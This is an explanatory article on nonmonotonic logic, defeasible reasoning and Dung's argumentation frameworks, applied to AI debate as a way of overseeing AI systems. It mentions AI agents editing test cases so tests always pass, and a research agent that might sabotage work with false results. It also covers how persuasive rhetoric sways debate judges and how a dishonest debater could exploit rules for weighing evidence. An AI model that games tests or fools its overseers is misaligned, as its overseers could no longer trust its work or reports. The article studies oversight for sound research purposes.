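# Nonmonotonic logic, abstract argumentation and AI debate as a method of oversight

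## What is AI debate, and what is a defeasible argument?

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems in which two systems argue about an answer and a weaker judge, a person or a less capable model, decides which one wins. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed it for tasks whose results people cannot check unaided. A person who would never find the mistake in a long proof or a large program may recognise it once another system points it out. Developers can use the verdict to reward the winning system in training, or to decide whether to trust an answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) considers an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by producing false results.

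A defeasible argument supports its conclusion but can stop supporting it when further information arrives. "The wall looks grey, so it is grey" is a good argument until someone mentions that the room is dim. Philosophers of law and of knowledge took up such arguments in the late 1940s and the 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*. AI researchers encountered the same problem in planning. A planning program has to presume that things stay the same unless something changes them, and drop that presumption when it turns out to be false. From about 1980, researchers built logics for this kind of reasoning, called nonmonotonic logics. Most of what two AI systems could tell a judge about a practical question is defeasible, so a theory of when such arguments stand should be relevant to debate.

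### The 2018 game

Irving and colleagues describe the simplest version of the game in five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is the other's loss, and each debater maximises its own chance of winning.

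A human judge also needs instructions, for instance to choose the debater "who said the most useful true thing". After training, the system can give its answer without arguing for it.

The hope for debate depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings but not others. Where it holds, they expect both debaters to do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can.

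Irving and colleagues illustrate debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate continues until one player sees no further statement that would change the judge's mind and resigns. Neither lists everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or the month of the year. If Alice had responded to Bob's answer by switching to Hawaii, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Alaska was not the best answer. A debate therefore follows a single path through the tree of all possible arguments, and when both players are strong, that path is evidence about the whole tree. Irving and colleagues compare this with the board game Go, where a novice cannot tell whether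 an opening move is good but can count the score after two experts have played the game out.

They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was an image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from six pixels. It was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were chosen at random. When two debaters, one honest and one lying, each committed to a digit and took turns revealing pixels, its accuracy rose to 88.9%. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48.2% to 85.2%. Having only two digits to choose between made the judge's task easier, though the liar got credit if any of the nine possible lies worked. The debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not misreport them. In a debate in words, the judge has that protection only if it can check the evidence.

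### How far optimal play can reach

Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm H to see how much debate could, in principle, add to a judge's abilities. H reads the question q and the debaters' statements and outputs yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input. Complexity theory sorts yes-or-no questions into classes by the time or memory needed to answer them, and several of these classes correspond to debates of different lengths. In the formulas below, ∃x means "there is an x such that" and ∀x means "for every x", where x and y are short enough for H to read.

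| Class | Form of the question | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| P | H(q) | An algorithm can answer the question in polynomial time. |
| NP | ∃x H(q, x) | Every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. |
| coNP | ∀x H(q, x) | Every "no" has a short proof, such as a counterexample, that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), or the same with ∀ first | The answer turns on whether one side has a move that no reply can beat. |
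| PSPACE | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) | An algorithm can answer the question with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. |

Questions about software crashes are examples, as long as input size and running time have fixed limits. Whether some input crashes a program is an NP question, because a crashing input proves the answer is yes. Whether the program never crashes on any input is a coNP question. Whether some short repair would prevent every crash is a question at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

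Irving and colleagues proved that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge such that optimal play, with polynomially many statements, gives the right answer. This works because the players' alternating turns act like the quantifiers in a logical formula. Alice, who wants H to output yes, needs only one good statement ("there is"), but it has to survive whatever Bob says next ("for every"). She can therefore force a win exactly when the whole formula is true. A judge working alone handles P, a judge with one adviser handles NP, and each further turn adds a quantifier. The last step of the proof is the textbook result that every PSPACE question can be written as such a formula with polynomially many quantifiers. Debate cannot solve problems outside PSPACE, since a computer can run through all possible debates one after another while keeping only the current one in memory.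 *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying idea to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, a model of computation in which the two quantifiers take turns.

Counting primes illustrates the theorem. Suppose the question is how many primes lie below a given n-bit number. Testing one number is quick, but there are up to 2ⁿ of them. Alice states the total and the count for the lower half of the range, which together fix the count for the upper half. If the total is wrong, at least one of the half-counts is wrong too, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After about n rounds, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests it. For n = 100, about 100 rounds and one test replace up to about 10³⁰ tests.

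But to know which half is wrong, Bob has to be able to count the primes himself. The theorem assumes he can, because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call the complexity results analogies only and do not expect practical machine learning to cover all of PSPACE. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues take this concern further in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026). They point out that a winning strategy can exist without any training process finding it, and they doubt that any physical computer will solve the worst cases of even NP-hard problems, which are at least as hard as everything in NP. Debaters with limited computation can also produce flawed arguments that neither side can refute in time. Later protocols, such as the one in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), try to solve this problem.

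P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE, but no published proof shows that any of these classes differ. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) still listed P versus NP as unsolved in late November 2026. On the same day, *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) covered talk of unpublished AI results. If P equalled PSPACE, the theorem would still be true, but a polynomial-time judge could in principle answer all these questions without debaters.

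### Arguments that new information can defeat

The theorem treats statements as strings that H can read, while the theory of argument concerns their internal structure. An argument consists of premises and a conclusion that they support. In a deductively valid argument, the conclusion cannot be false if the premises are true. It follows that if A and B entail C, then A, B and any further premise D also entail C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) calls this property monotonicity. Defeasible arguments lack it, and a logic is nonmonotonic when adding a premise can remove a conclusion.

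Suppose an AI agent has written a patch (a small change to a program), and a developer has to decide whether to install it. Three arguments come up in turn.

- **a**: The patch is safe, because all the tests pass.
- **b**: The agent edited the tests, so their passing shows little.
- **c**: The diff, the line-by-line record of changes, shows that the edit only corrected a typo.

The example is plausible, since Li and colleagues note that AI systems in slightly misconfigured training environments often edit test cases so that the tests always pass.

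From "all the tests pass" alone, the developer may conclude that the patch is safe. If the developer learns that the agent edited the tests, the conclusion no longer follows, although every test still passes. If the developer then learns about the typo, the conclusion follows again. In the textbook *Computational Argumentation* (Prakken, 2025), *a* is still an argument after new information is added, but the information allows a counterargument. Whether the conclusion holds depends on the balance between the two.

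Prakken distinguishes three ways to attack an argument. A rebuttal attacks the conclusion, for example by arguing that the patch is unsafe because it writes passwords to a log file. Undermining attacks a premise, for example by arguing that two of the tests failed in the latest run. Undercutting attacks the step from premises to conclusion. Argument *b* is an undercutter because it denies neither the premise nor the conclusion of *a* and attacks only the link between them. The philosopher John Pollock, who introduced the idea, gives the example of an ornithologist called Herbert who reports that not all swans are white. A reliable friend then says that Herbert is incompetent. Pollock points out in *Defeasible Reasoning* that the friend has given no reason to think that all swans are white. The friend's remark only means that Herbert's report is no longer a good reason to believe otherwise.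 Similarly, *b* gives the developer no evidence that the patch is dangerous.

Rebuttal works in both directions, because a reason to think the patch is safe is also a reason to doubt that it is unsafe. Undercutting works in only one direction, because nothing in *a* is a reason to doubt that the agent edited the tests.

Deductive arguments can be attacked only on their premises. Alice could make argument *a* deductive by adding the premise that every patch that passes its tests is safe, but Bob would then use the edited tests as evidence against that premise. Their disagreement would now be about the premise, and it would be no easier to resolve. Prakken accepts that some exchanges are best understood this way, but people usually reason with rules of thumb whose exceptions nobody has listed in advance.

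Argument *c* keeps the premise that the agent edited the tests but attacks the inference from it to "their passing shows little". If *c* holds, *b* fails and *a* becomes acceptable again without any new support, which is called reinstatement. When there are more arguments and they attack each other in circles, working out which ones survive requires a formal semantics, a rule that specifies which sets of arguments can be accepted together.

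### Where the two subjects match and where they part

Irving and colleagues define their game in terms of complexity theory, so matching it to Prakken's categories is an inference from both sets of definitions. Much of the game fits those categories well. A debater's answer is a claim, an opponent's reply is a counterargument, and a later statement can defend an earlier one by attacking its attacker. The holiday debate has the same structure as the patch example. The passport objection attacks the case for Bali, and the reply about expedited service undermines a premise of that objection, which reinstates Bali.

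Debate resembles defeasible argument less closely when a debater has several arguments for one conclusion. For Pollock, a conclusion stands if at least one undefeated argument supports it. If the tests are worthless but an independent review also found the patch safe, the developer may still install it. Irving and colleagues want a debater to win by showing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, because only then can a single line of debate stand in for the whole tree. Under that rule, a debater with a true answer can lose by adding one bad argument to a good one. This is tolerable if training teaches debaters to use only their best arguments, but it means that a lost debate is not always evidence of a false claim.

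Undercutters cause a related difficulty. Suppose the debate stops after *b*. The developer has no good reason to call the patch either safe or unsafe, but the game must have a winner. Irving and colleagues partly address this by telling the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends the admission.

A deeper difference is where the arguments come from. The abstract theory that Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995 starts with an argumentation framework, a directed graph whose nodes are arguments and whose arrows are attacks. (Prakken calls the arrows "defeats" and keeps "attack" for a conflict that may or may not succeed.) Theorists usually take this graph as given and ask which of its arguments can be accepted. In AI debate, the players build the graph one statement at a time, and each picks the statement most likely to win. If Bob never notices that the agent edited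 the tests, the judge sees no attack on *a*, and the rules for evaluating the graph can't add one.

The judge also has to decide whether an attack is real. Argument *c* defeats *b* only if the edit corrected a typo, and someone has to read the diff to find out, because a one-character change to a comparison can look like a typo correction but switch off a test. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it. They had 369 people judge debates about detective stories with known culprits. In many of the debates, they had rewritten one side's speeches to add things like jargon, padding or fallacies. Verdicts moved 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side, whether or not it was accusing the right person. The researchers had kept only rewrites that swayed at least one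 AI judge beforehand, so the figure measures the effect of rhetoric selected to persuade. Training debaters on verdicts would also select for such rhetoric.

Such errors may do more harm than their number suggests. Lechner and colleagues study debaters who must learn the right answers from verdicts alone. They construct problems on which the best deterministic learner makes d mistakes in total if the judge is reliable, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs in k rounds.

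## How do logics let a conclusion be withdrawn?

Classical logic cannot reproduce the developer's changes of mind about the patch. Every line of a proof is a premise, an axiom or the result of applying a rule to earlier lines, so a proof remains valid when someone adds premises. McCarthy pointed out in *Circumscription* (1980) that no extra axiom or ordinary inference rule can change this. A logic that allows conclusions to be withdrawn has to take account of what does not follow from the premises.

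The logics that appeared from about 1980 let a conclusion be withdrawn in different ways. In default logic, each rule has a consistency condition. Circumscription keeps the classical rules but uses only the situations with the fewest exceptions. In defeasible logic, a proof must include answers to the counterarguments. The choice of logic affects what a reasoner concludes when two reasonable arguments conflict, and whether it can safely use an earlier conclusion as a premise.

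### Default logic

Default logic, which Raymond Reiter published in 1980, keeps classical logic for what is certain and adds rules for what is normally true. In the report version of *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), Reiter described its conclusions as beliefs that later observations may change or overturn. A default rule has the form

α : β / γ

A default rule, written α : β / γ, means that if α is established and β is consistent with what the reasoner accepts, the reasoner may conclude γ. Here α is the prerequisite, β the justification and γ the consequent. "Birds normally fly" becomes bird(x) : flies(x) / flies(x). Antoniou writes the presumption of innocence as accused(x) : innocent(x) / innocent(x), and notes that a default need not pick the most probable conclusion if acting on the opposite one could be disastrous.

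The phrase "what the reasoner accepts" is circular. What the reasoner accepts depends on which defaults it has applied, and whether a default applies depends on what the reasoner accepts. Reiter handled this circularity with a fixed point, which is something that an operation maps to itself. Let W be the set of certain facts and D the set of defaults. For any set of sentences S, let Γ(S) be the smallest set that meets three conditions.

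1. It contains W.
2. It contains everything that follows from it in classical logic.
3. If α : β / γ is in D, α is in Γ(S) and ¬β is not in S, then γ is in Γ(S).

A set E is an extension if Γ(E) = E. In practice, one guesses E and uses the guess only to discard the defaults whose justifications contradict it. The remaining defaults work like ordinary inference rules, and E is an extension if W and those rules yield exactly E.

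Defining an extension as a smallest set that contains the facts and obeys the defaults would let in unsupported claims. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński give an example in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning* (2007). Suppose there are no facts and one default, "if a is consistent, conclude b". The set consisting of ¬a and its consequences obeys the default, because a is not consistent with it, and no smaller part of it would do, even though nothing supports ¬a. Reiter's definition excludes this set because Γ has to build every member of an extension up from the facts.

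Two defaults are enough to reproduce the patch example:

- passes : reliable ∧ safe / safe
- edited : ¬typo / ¬reliable

The default for safety is that a patch that passes its tests is safe, provided that it is consistent to assume that the results are reliable and the patch is safe. The default about editing is that edited tests make the results unreliable unless the edit only corrected a typo. If the only fact is that the tests pass, there is one extension, and it contains "safe". If we add the fact that the agent edited the tests, "¬reliable" follows, so the default for safety no longer applies. The new extension contains neither "safe" nor "¬safe", which is how an undercutter should work. If we also add the fact that the edit only corrected a typo, the default for safety applies again and the extension contains "safe".

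Some theories have more than one extension. The standard example is the Nixon diamond, named after the shape of its diagram. Richard Nixon was a Quaker and a Republican. Quakers are normally pacifists, and Republicans normally are not:

- quaker : pacifist / pacifist
- republican : ¬pacifist / ¬pacifist

If we guess that Nixon was a pacifist, the Republican default fails its consistency test and the Quaker default applies, so the result matches the guess. Guessing that he was not a pacifist works equally well. A guess that includes neither conclusion fails, because both defaults would then apply. So there are two extensions, and they contradict each other. Brewka and colleagues note that any two different extensions contradict each other when every default is normal, meaning that its justification is the same as its consequent.

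A credulous reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one extension, and a sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in all of them. The sceptic therefore takes no view on whether Nixon was a pacifist. Suppose, though, that pacifists and non-pacifists are both normally interested in politics. Both extensions then contain "Nixon was interested in politics", although the two arguments for it start from incompatible claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) cites the philosopher John Horty's advice to draw such conclusions when the benefit is large compared with the harm of being wrong, and to avoid them as that harm grows. A judge would face the same choice if two debaters reached the same answer by arguments that refute each other.

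Some theories also have no extension at all. An example is the theory with no facts and the single default "if p is consistent, conclude ¬p". If E does not contain ¬p, then p is consistent with E, so the default applies and Γ(E) contains ¬p. If E does contain ¬p, the default does not apply, and Γ(E) lacks ¬p because nothing else supports it. In both cases Γ(E) differs from E, so E is not an extension. This default also affects conclusions that have nothing to do with p. If it is added to the two defaults about the patch, the combined theory has no extension either. A sceptic who accepts whatever is in every extension would then have to accept every sentence, because there is no extension that leaves any of them out.

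Normal defaults avoid this problem, and every theory that has only normal defaults has an extension. But the default for safety above isn't normal, and Brewka and colleagues say that interactions between defaults generally require non-normal rules. Witold Łukaszewicz instead changed the definition of an extension so that the reasoner keeps a list of the justifications used so far and never applies a default whose consequent contradicts any of them or its own justifications. "If p is consistent, conclude ¬p" then never applies and doesn't affect the rest of the theory. Extensions are still not easy to find, because Reiter's definition gives a way to check a guess but no way to construct an extension. This is one reason default reasoning is computationally harder than classical deduction, given the usual assumptions of complexity theory.

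### Circumscription

McCarthy started from what he called the qualification problem. A rowboat will get people across a river if it has oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other, but someone can always think of another condition. He also imagined giving someone a puzzle about crossing a river by boat. The person proposes walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, which the puzzle neither mentions nor excludes. If the setter then excludes bridges, the person suggests a helicopter.

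Circumscription is a rule for conjecturing that there are no exceptions beyond those that the facts require. In *Applications of Circumscription to Formalizing Common Sense Knowledge* (1984), McCarthy applies it to a predicate ab, for "abnormal". "Birds normally fly" becomes an ordinary classical sentence:

bird(x) ∧ ¬ab(x) → flies(x)

On its own this is useless for a bird called Tweety, because nobody can prove that Tweety is not abnormal. Let A(ab, flies) stand for everything known, as one long sentence. Circumscribing ab replaces it with a stronger sentence:

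A(ab, flies) ∧ ¬∃p ∃f [A(p, f) ∧ p < ab]

Here p < ab means that everything satisfying p also satisfies ab, but not the other way round. The whole formula means that the facts are true and that the set of abnormal things could not lose any members without contradicting them, even if we changed which things fly. Equivalently, a conclusion follows by circumscription if it is true in every minimal model. A model is a complete situation in which the facts are true, and it is minimal if no other model's set of abnormal things is a proper subset of its own.

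If Tweety is a bird and nothing more is known, Tweety is not abnormal in any minimal model, and therefore flies. If we add that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins do not fly, Tweety is abnormal in every model, and the conclusion no longer follows. If the facts require only that Tweety or Polly is abnormal, Tweety is the exception in some minimal models and Polly in the others. The reasoner can conclude that exactly one of them is abnormal, but not which one.

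The formula includes the variable f because its user must specify what may change during the minimisation. If the set of flying things stayed fixed, a model in which Tweety is normal and flies could not count as better than one in which Tweety is abnormal and does not fly. Letting too much change also causes problems. McCarthy's axioms for birds treat any bird as an exception to the rule that things do not fly, so if the sets of birds, penguins, ostriches and canaries may change too, minimising exceptions leads to a model with no birds. McCarthy proposed storing these choices in a separate "policy" database but admitted that he was not satisfied with the idea.

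McCarthy also described a use of nonmonotonic reasoning as a communication convention, in which silence means that nothing unusual applies, regardless of how common exceptions are. Suppose a customer orders a bird cage and the builder leaves off the top. The customer need not pay, even though nobody said that the bird could fly. If the bird was a penguin, it was the customer's job to say so. A judge in an AI debate relies on a similar convention, though this is an inference from McCarthy's example. If Bob has raised no exception to Alice's rule, the judge presumes that there isn't one. That presumption is reliable only to the extent that Bob knows about exceptions and has an incentive to raise them.

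### The Yale shooting problem

Logicians hoped that circumscription would also solve the frame problem, which is how to represent everything that an action leaves unchanged. When Fred walks to the kitchen, the walls keep their colour and the chairs stay where they are, and logicians wanted to avoid writing a separate axiom for each such fact. The obvious solution is a single rule of persistence, under which facts stay the same unless something abnormal happens. In 1987 Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott at Yale showed that this rule gives the wrong answer in a story with only three events.

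Someone loads a gun between times 0 and 1, waits between times 1 and 2, and fires it at Fred between times 2 and 3. In a simplified notation, the axioms are:

- alive(0)
- loaded(1)
- loaded(2) → ¬alive(3) ∧ ab(alive, 2)
- f(t) ∧ ¬ab(f, t) → f(t+1), where f is "alive" or "loaded"

Here ab(f, t) means that f is an exception, just after time t, to the rule that facts persist. Firing a loaded gun at Fred creates such an exception for "alive", because it kills him. People who hear the story expect the gun to stay loaded and Fred to die. But when the reasoner minimises ab and lets "alive" and "loaded" vary, two outcomes remain possible.

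| | Fred dies | The gun becomes unloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Time 1 | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun loaded |
| Time 2 | Alive, gun loaded | Alive, gun not loaded |
| Time 3 | Dead | Alive |
| Exceptions | ab(alive, 2) | ab(loaded, 1) |

Each outcome has one exception to the persistence rule, and neither set of exceptions contains the other, so both are minimal. We can therefore conclude only that either Fred died or the gun somehow became unloaded during the wait. Writing the rule as a set of defaults gives the same result, with one extension for each outcome.

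The unwanted outcome arises because a classical implication entails its contrapositive. If one presumes that Fred stays alive, then the gun was not loaded at time 2, so something happened to it during the wait. People do not reason this way, because they think the loaded gun causes Fred's death but do not think his survival causes the gun to be unloaded.

As an early repair, Yoav Shoham and others proposed preferring outcomes whose exceptions come as late as possible. This rule picks the outcome in which Fred dies, but it fails when the reasoner has to explain a past event. If a car has disappeared from a car park by the evening, the rule puts the theft at the last possible moment, which nothing in the evidence supports.

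Causal repairs worked better. Vladimir Lifschitz introduced an explicit predicate for causing and minimised that predicate instead, with the rule that a fact changes only if some action causes it to. Loading causes the gun to be loaded, and firing a loaded gun causes death. No axiom gives waiting any effect, so the gun stays loaded and Fred dies. Reiter later wrote the same idea into the axioms, so that the gun is loaded after an action exactly if the action loaded it, or it was loaded before and the action did not unload it. However, someone has to list the causes, and the answer will be wrong if the list is incomplete.

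The same problem could arise in debate, though this is again an inference. Suppose Alice argues that the shot killed Fred, and Bob replies that the gun may have lost its load. Bob's story contradicts no evidence and needs no more exceptions than Alice's, so counting exceptions gives a judge no reason to reject it. A judge who follows the causal repairs would instead ask Bob what unloaded the gun.

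Mott discussed the example in *Default non-monotonic logic*, a review of the field, as a criticism of nonmonotonic logic in general. One small story could count against the whole field because such stories were most of the evidence it had. According to van Eemeren and colleagues in *Argumentation and Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the researcher Matthew Ginsberg complained that work had moved away from building intelligent systems towards simple examples and mathematics, and that hardly anyone outside the field could check its value.

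### Defeasible logic

Default logic and circumscription define acceptable conclusions by a condition on the whole theory. Donald Nute's defeasible logic instead specifies what counts as a proof of each conclusion. Grigoris Antoniou, David Billington, Guido Governatori and Michael Maher later developed this logic, which has four components besides the facts.

- A strict rule, A → B, has no exceptions. Penguins are birds.
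- A defeasible rule, A ⇒ B, can fail. Birds normally fly.
- A defeater, A ⇝ B, can prevent the opposite conclusion but cannot establish B. A bird with an injured wing might not fly.
- A priority, r > s, means that rule r wins if it conflicts with rule s.

If the facts and strict rules alone prove q, no further proof is needed. Otherwise, a defeasible proof of q has three requirements. First, there must be a strict or defeasible rule for q whose conditions have already been proved. Second, the facts and strict rules must not prove ¬q. Third, every rule for ¬q, including each defeater, must either have a condition that demonstrably has no proof or have lower priority than some applicable rule for q. The higher-priority rule need not be the one that met the first requirement, so different rules for q can override different rules for ¬q.

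In the Nixon diamond, this procedure proves neither "pacifist" nor "¬pacifist", because the two rules conflict and neither has priority over the other. Since there are no alternative extensions to search, reasoning in this logic takes much less computation.

Defeaters resemble Pollock's undercutters but are less precise. Argument *b*, about the edited tests, does not affect other arguments for safety. But when it is written as a defeater, "edited ⇝ ¬safe", it opposes every rule for safety. An independent review would then establish the patch's safety only if the rule about reviews had priority over the defeater.

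Many priorities come from specificity. A rule about penguins beats a rule about birds, since every penguin is a bird. Others depend on the reliability of a source or the rank of a law, and people can argue about them. In an example from Prakken, a newspaper wants to report a minister's illness. One principle forbids publishing private information without consent, while another permits publishing anything of public significance. The dispute is undecided until one side argues for a ranking of the two principles, namely that privacy has priority when, as in this case, the illness is unlikely to affect the minister's work.

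A harder question is what to do with a conclusion that depends on an undecided one. Suppose an access log suggests that the agent tampered with the tests, while the files' checksums suggest that it did not. Neither source has priority. There are four rules:

- log entry ⇒ tampered
- checksums match ⇒ ¬tampered
- tampered ⇒ ¬safe
- tests pass ⇒ safe

The evidence about tampering is ambiguous because there is a case for it and a case against it, and neither defeats the other. In Nute's logic, "tampered" then has no proof, so the rule from tampering to danger does not apply, and "safe" follows from the passing tests. Logicians call this ambiguity blocking. Antoniou, Billington, Governatori and Maher also defined a variant with ambiguity propagation, in which an objection counts as long as there is some support for its conditions, even if they have no proof. The suspicion of tampering is then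 enough to prevent the conclusion that the patch is safe, but not enough to establish that it is unsafe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the name "zombie" for an argument that nobody accepts but that can still defeat others.

The better policy depends on the purpose. A criminal trial favours blocking, because contested evidence of guilt should not cancel the presumption of innocence. A developer deciding whether to install a patch has more reason to worry about an unresolved suspicion, which favours propagation. In AI debate, the definitions suggest that each policy would reward a different trick. Under blocking, a dishonest debater could neutralise a serious accusation by producing one piece of contrary evidence of equal weight. Under propagation, the debater could keep a sound conclusion from being accepted by making an accusation that the other side can dispute but not outrank.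 No published experiment appears to compare the two policies in AI debate.

### Cautious monotony

A nonmonotonic logic gives up the guarantee that conclusions survive new premises. It would be strange, though, if they failed to survive a premise that the reasoner had already concluded. Kraus, Lehmann and Magidor made this a basic requirement in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning, Preferential Models and Cumulative Logics* (1990), following earlier work by Dov Gabbay. Write α |~ β for "if α, then normally β". Two rules govern the reuse of conclusions:

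- **Cut:** if α |~ β and α ∧ β |~ γ, then α |~ γ.
- **Cautious monotony:** if α |~ β and α |~ γ, then α ∧ β |~ γ.

The rule of cut ensures that adding an established conclusion to the premises brings no new conclusions, and the rule of cautious monotony ensures that it removes none. Kraus and colleagues illustrate cautious monotony with someone who expects rain tonight and expects a horse called Fireball to win tomorrow. If that person learns that it did rain, they should still expect Fireball to win.

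Circumscription satisfies both rules, at least when all the models are finite. To prove cautious monotony, suppose β is true in every minimal model of α, and let M be a minimal model of α ∧ β. If some model of α had fewer exceptions than M, then some minimal model of α would too. β would be true in that minimal model, so it would be a model of α ∧ β with fewer exceptions than M, which is impossible. So every minimal model of α ∧ β is also a minimal model of α, and whatever is true in all minimal models of α is true in all minimal models of α ∧ β. The Yale shooting problem shows that a logic can satisfy both rules and still give poor answers.

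Default logic obeys cut but can violate cautious monotony, as David Makinson showed, even when all its defaults are normal. His counterexample has no facts and two defaults:

- : p / p
- p ∨ q : ¬p / ¬p

The default for p has no prerequisite, so it applies whenever p is consistent. The default against p can apply only if p ∨ q has been derived. If a guessed extension contains p, the default for p applies and the default against p fails its consistency test, which confirms the guess. If the guess contains ¬p instead, the default for p fails its test, so p ∨ q cannot be derived. Without p ∨ q, ¬p cannot be derived either, and the guess fails. The only extension therefore consists of p and its consequences, including p ∨ q, so a sceptical reasoner accepts both p and p ∨ q.

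If we next add p ∨ q to the facts, the extension with p remains. But the guess that contains ¬p now succeeds too, because the prerequisite of the default against p no longer depends on p. This second extension also contains q, which follows from ¬p and p ∨ q. The sceptical reasoner therefore no longer accepts p, even though the only added fact, p ∨ q, already followed from p.

If "normally" means "in almost all cases", a single careful reasoner would not hold both defaults. When almost all cases are p cases, almost all p-or-q cases are p cases too, so the default against p has to be wrong. In a debate, however, the rules come from two opponents, and nobody has checked that they are compatible.

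Makinson's example has a consequence for debate, though this is an inference and not a published result about any protocol. Suppose a series of debates aims to find a software fault, and the judge records each settled claim as a premise for later debates. Alice's rule is that faults of this kind are normally in the parser. Bob's rule is that a fault known to be in the parser or the network code is normally not in the parser. The first debate settles that the fault is in the parser. The judge also records "the parser or the network code", which follows trivially. A later debate starts from that recorded claim alone. Bob can now use it to argue that the fault is not in the parser and must therefore be in the network code. Nobody has offered evidence that the fault is in the network code, and the judge recorded the premise Bob relies on only because the first debate placed the fault in the parser,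 which Bob now denies.

A judge who thinks in probabilities can have the same problem. Suppose the judge accepts any claim that is more than 50% likely. Out of ten equally likely cases, β is true in six, γ is true in six, and both are true in only two, so the judge accepts each claim. Once β becomes a premise, only six cases remain, and γ is true in two of them, so its probability falls from 60% to 33%, below the threshold. Kraus and colleagues note that fixed thresholds also violate cut, so a chain of individually acceptable steps can end in an unacceptable conclusion.

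Brewka proposed a repair for default logic in *Cumulative default logic* (1992). The reasoner stores each conclusion with the assumptions behind it, and may apply a default only if the default's assumptions are consistent with all those already in use. In Makinson's example, the reasoner would store p ∨ q with the label "assuming p". The default that concludes ¬p could not use it, because ¬p contradicts the label, so the second extension would not appear.

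A debate protocol could do the same by recording "the parser or the network code, assuming the parser". Bob would then need independent grounds for the claim before using it against the parser, and if later evidence cleared the parser, the judge would know that the claim had lost its support. But the labels would grow each time a claim was reused, and a judge short of time may be tempted to drop them. Conclusions deduced from premises that are certain need no labels. In the prime-counting debate, for example, once the debaters have proved the count for half the range, no later argument can overturn it.

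## Which arguments survive when arguments attack each other?

Default logic, circumscription and defeasible logic each combine a way of building arguments with a test for which conclusions stand. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) kept only the test. Guided by the old saying "The one who has the last word laughs best", he used only the attacks between arguments, not their contents, to define which arguments a reasonable person could accept together.

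### Conflict and defence

An argumentation framework is a pair (A, R), where A is a set of arguments and R is a set of attacks. If (x, y) is in R, then x attacks y. In the patch example, *a* is the argument from passing tests, *b* is the point about the edited tests and *c* is the reply about the typo, so A = {a, b, c} and R = {(b, a), (c, b)}.

Dung's definitions need two conditions on a set S of arguments.

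- S is **conflict-free** if no argument in S attacks an argument in S.
- S **defends** an argument x if, for every argument that attacks x, some member of S attacks that attacker.

If x has no attackers, every set defends it, even the empty set. The characteristic function F takes a set S and returns all the arguments that S defends. A set is **admissible** if it is conflict-free and defends all its members. Someone could therefore maintain an admissible set against every objection in the framework without contradicting themselves. In the patch example, the admissible sets are ∅, {c} and {a, c}. The set {a} is not admissible because nothing in it attacks *b*.

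If an admissible set S defends an argument x, then adding x to S gives another admissible set. The new set could fail to be admissible only if x conflicted with a member of S. Suppose a member attacks x. Since S defends x, some member of S must attack that member, which is impossible because S is conflict-free. Suppose instead that x attacks a member. Since S defends that member, something in S attacks x, which is the previous case. So a judge can add defended arguments to a position one at a time without checking for new contradictions.

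The standard semantics differ in how far they extend a position. Dvořák and Dunne's *Computational Problems in Formal Argumentation and their Complexity* defines all the semantics below.

| Semantics | Condition on the set S |
|---|---|
| Complete | S is conflict-free and S = F(S), so it contains exactly the arguments that it defends. |
| Grounded | S is the smallest complete set. |
| Preferred | S is admissible, and no larger admissible set contains it. |
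| Stable | S is conflict-free and attacks every argument outside it. |
| Ideal | S is the largest admissible set that lies inside every preferred set. |

Every stable set is preferred, and every preferred set is complete. Every framework has exactly one grounded set, exactly one ideal set and at least one preferred set. A framework may have no stable set, for instance when an argument attacks itself or three arguments attack each other in a circle.

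### Computing the patch example

The grounded set can be built up from nothing. Start with the empty set and apply F until the result stops changing:

- F(∅) = {c}, because only *c* has no attackers.
- F({c}) = {a, c}, because *c* attacks *b*, the only attacker of *a*.
- F({a, c}) = {a, c}, because nothing in the set attacks *c*, the attacker of *b*.

The grounded set is {a, c}, so the developer may again conclude that the patch is safe. This procedure ends at the grounded set for any finite framework. A set defends everything that its subsets defend, so applying F again never removes an argument already collected. The theory is still nonmonotonic because adding an argument to the framework can change F. If Bob found an unanswered objection to *c*, the first step would no longer collect *c*.

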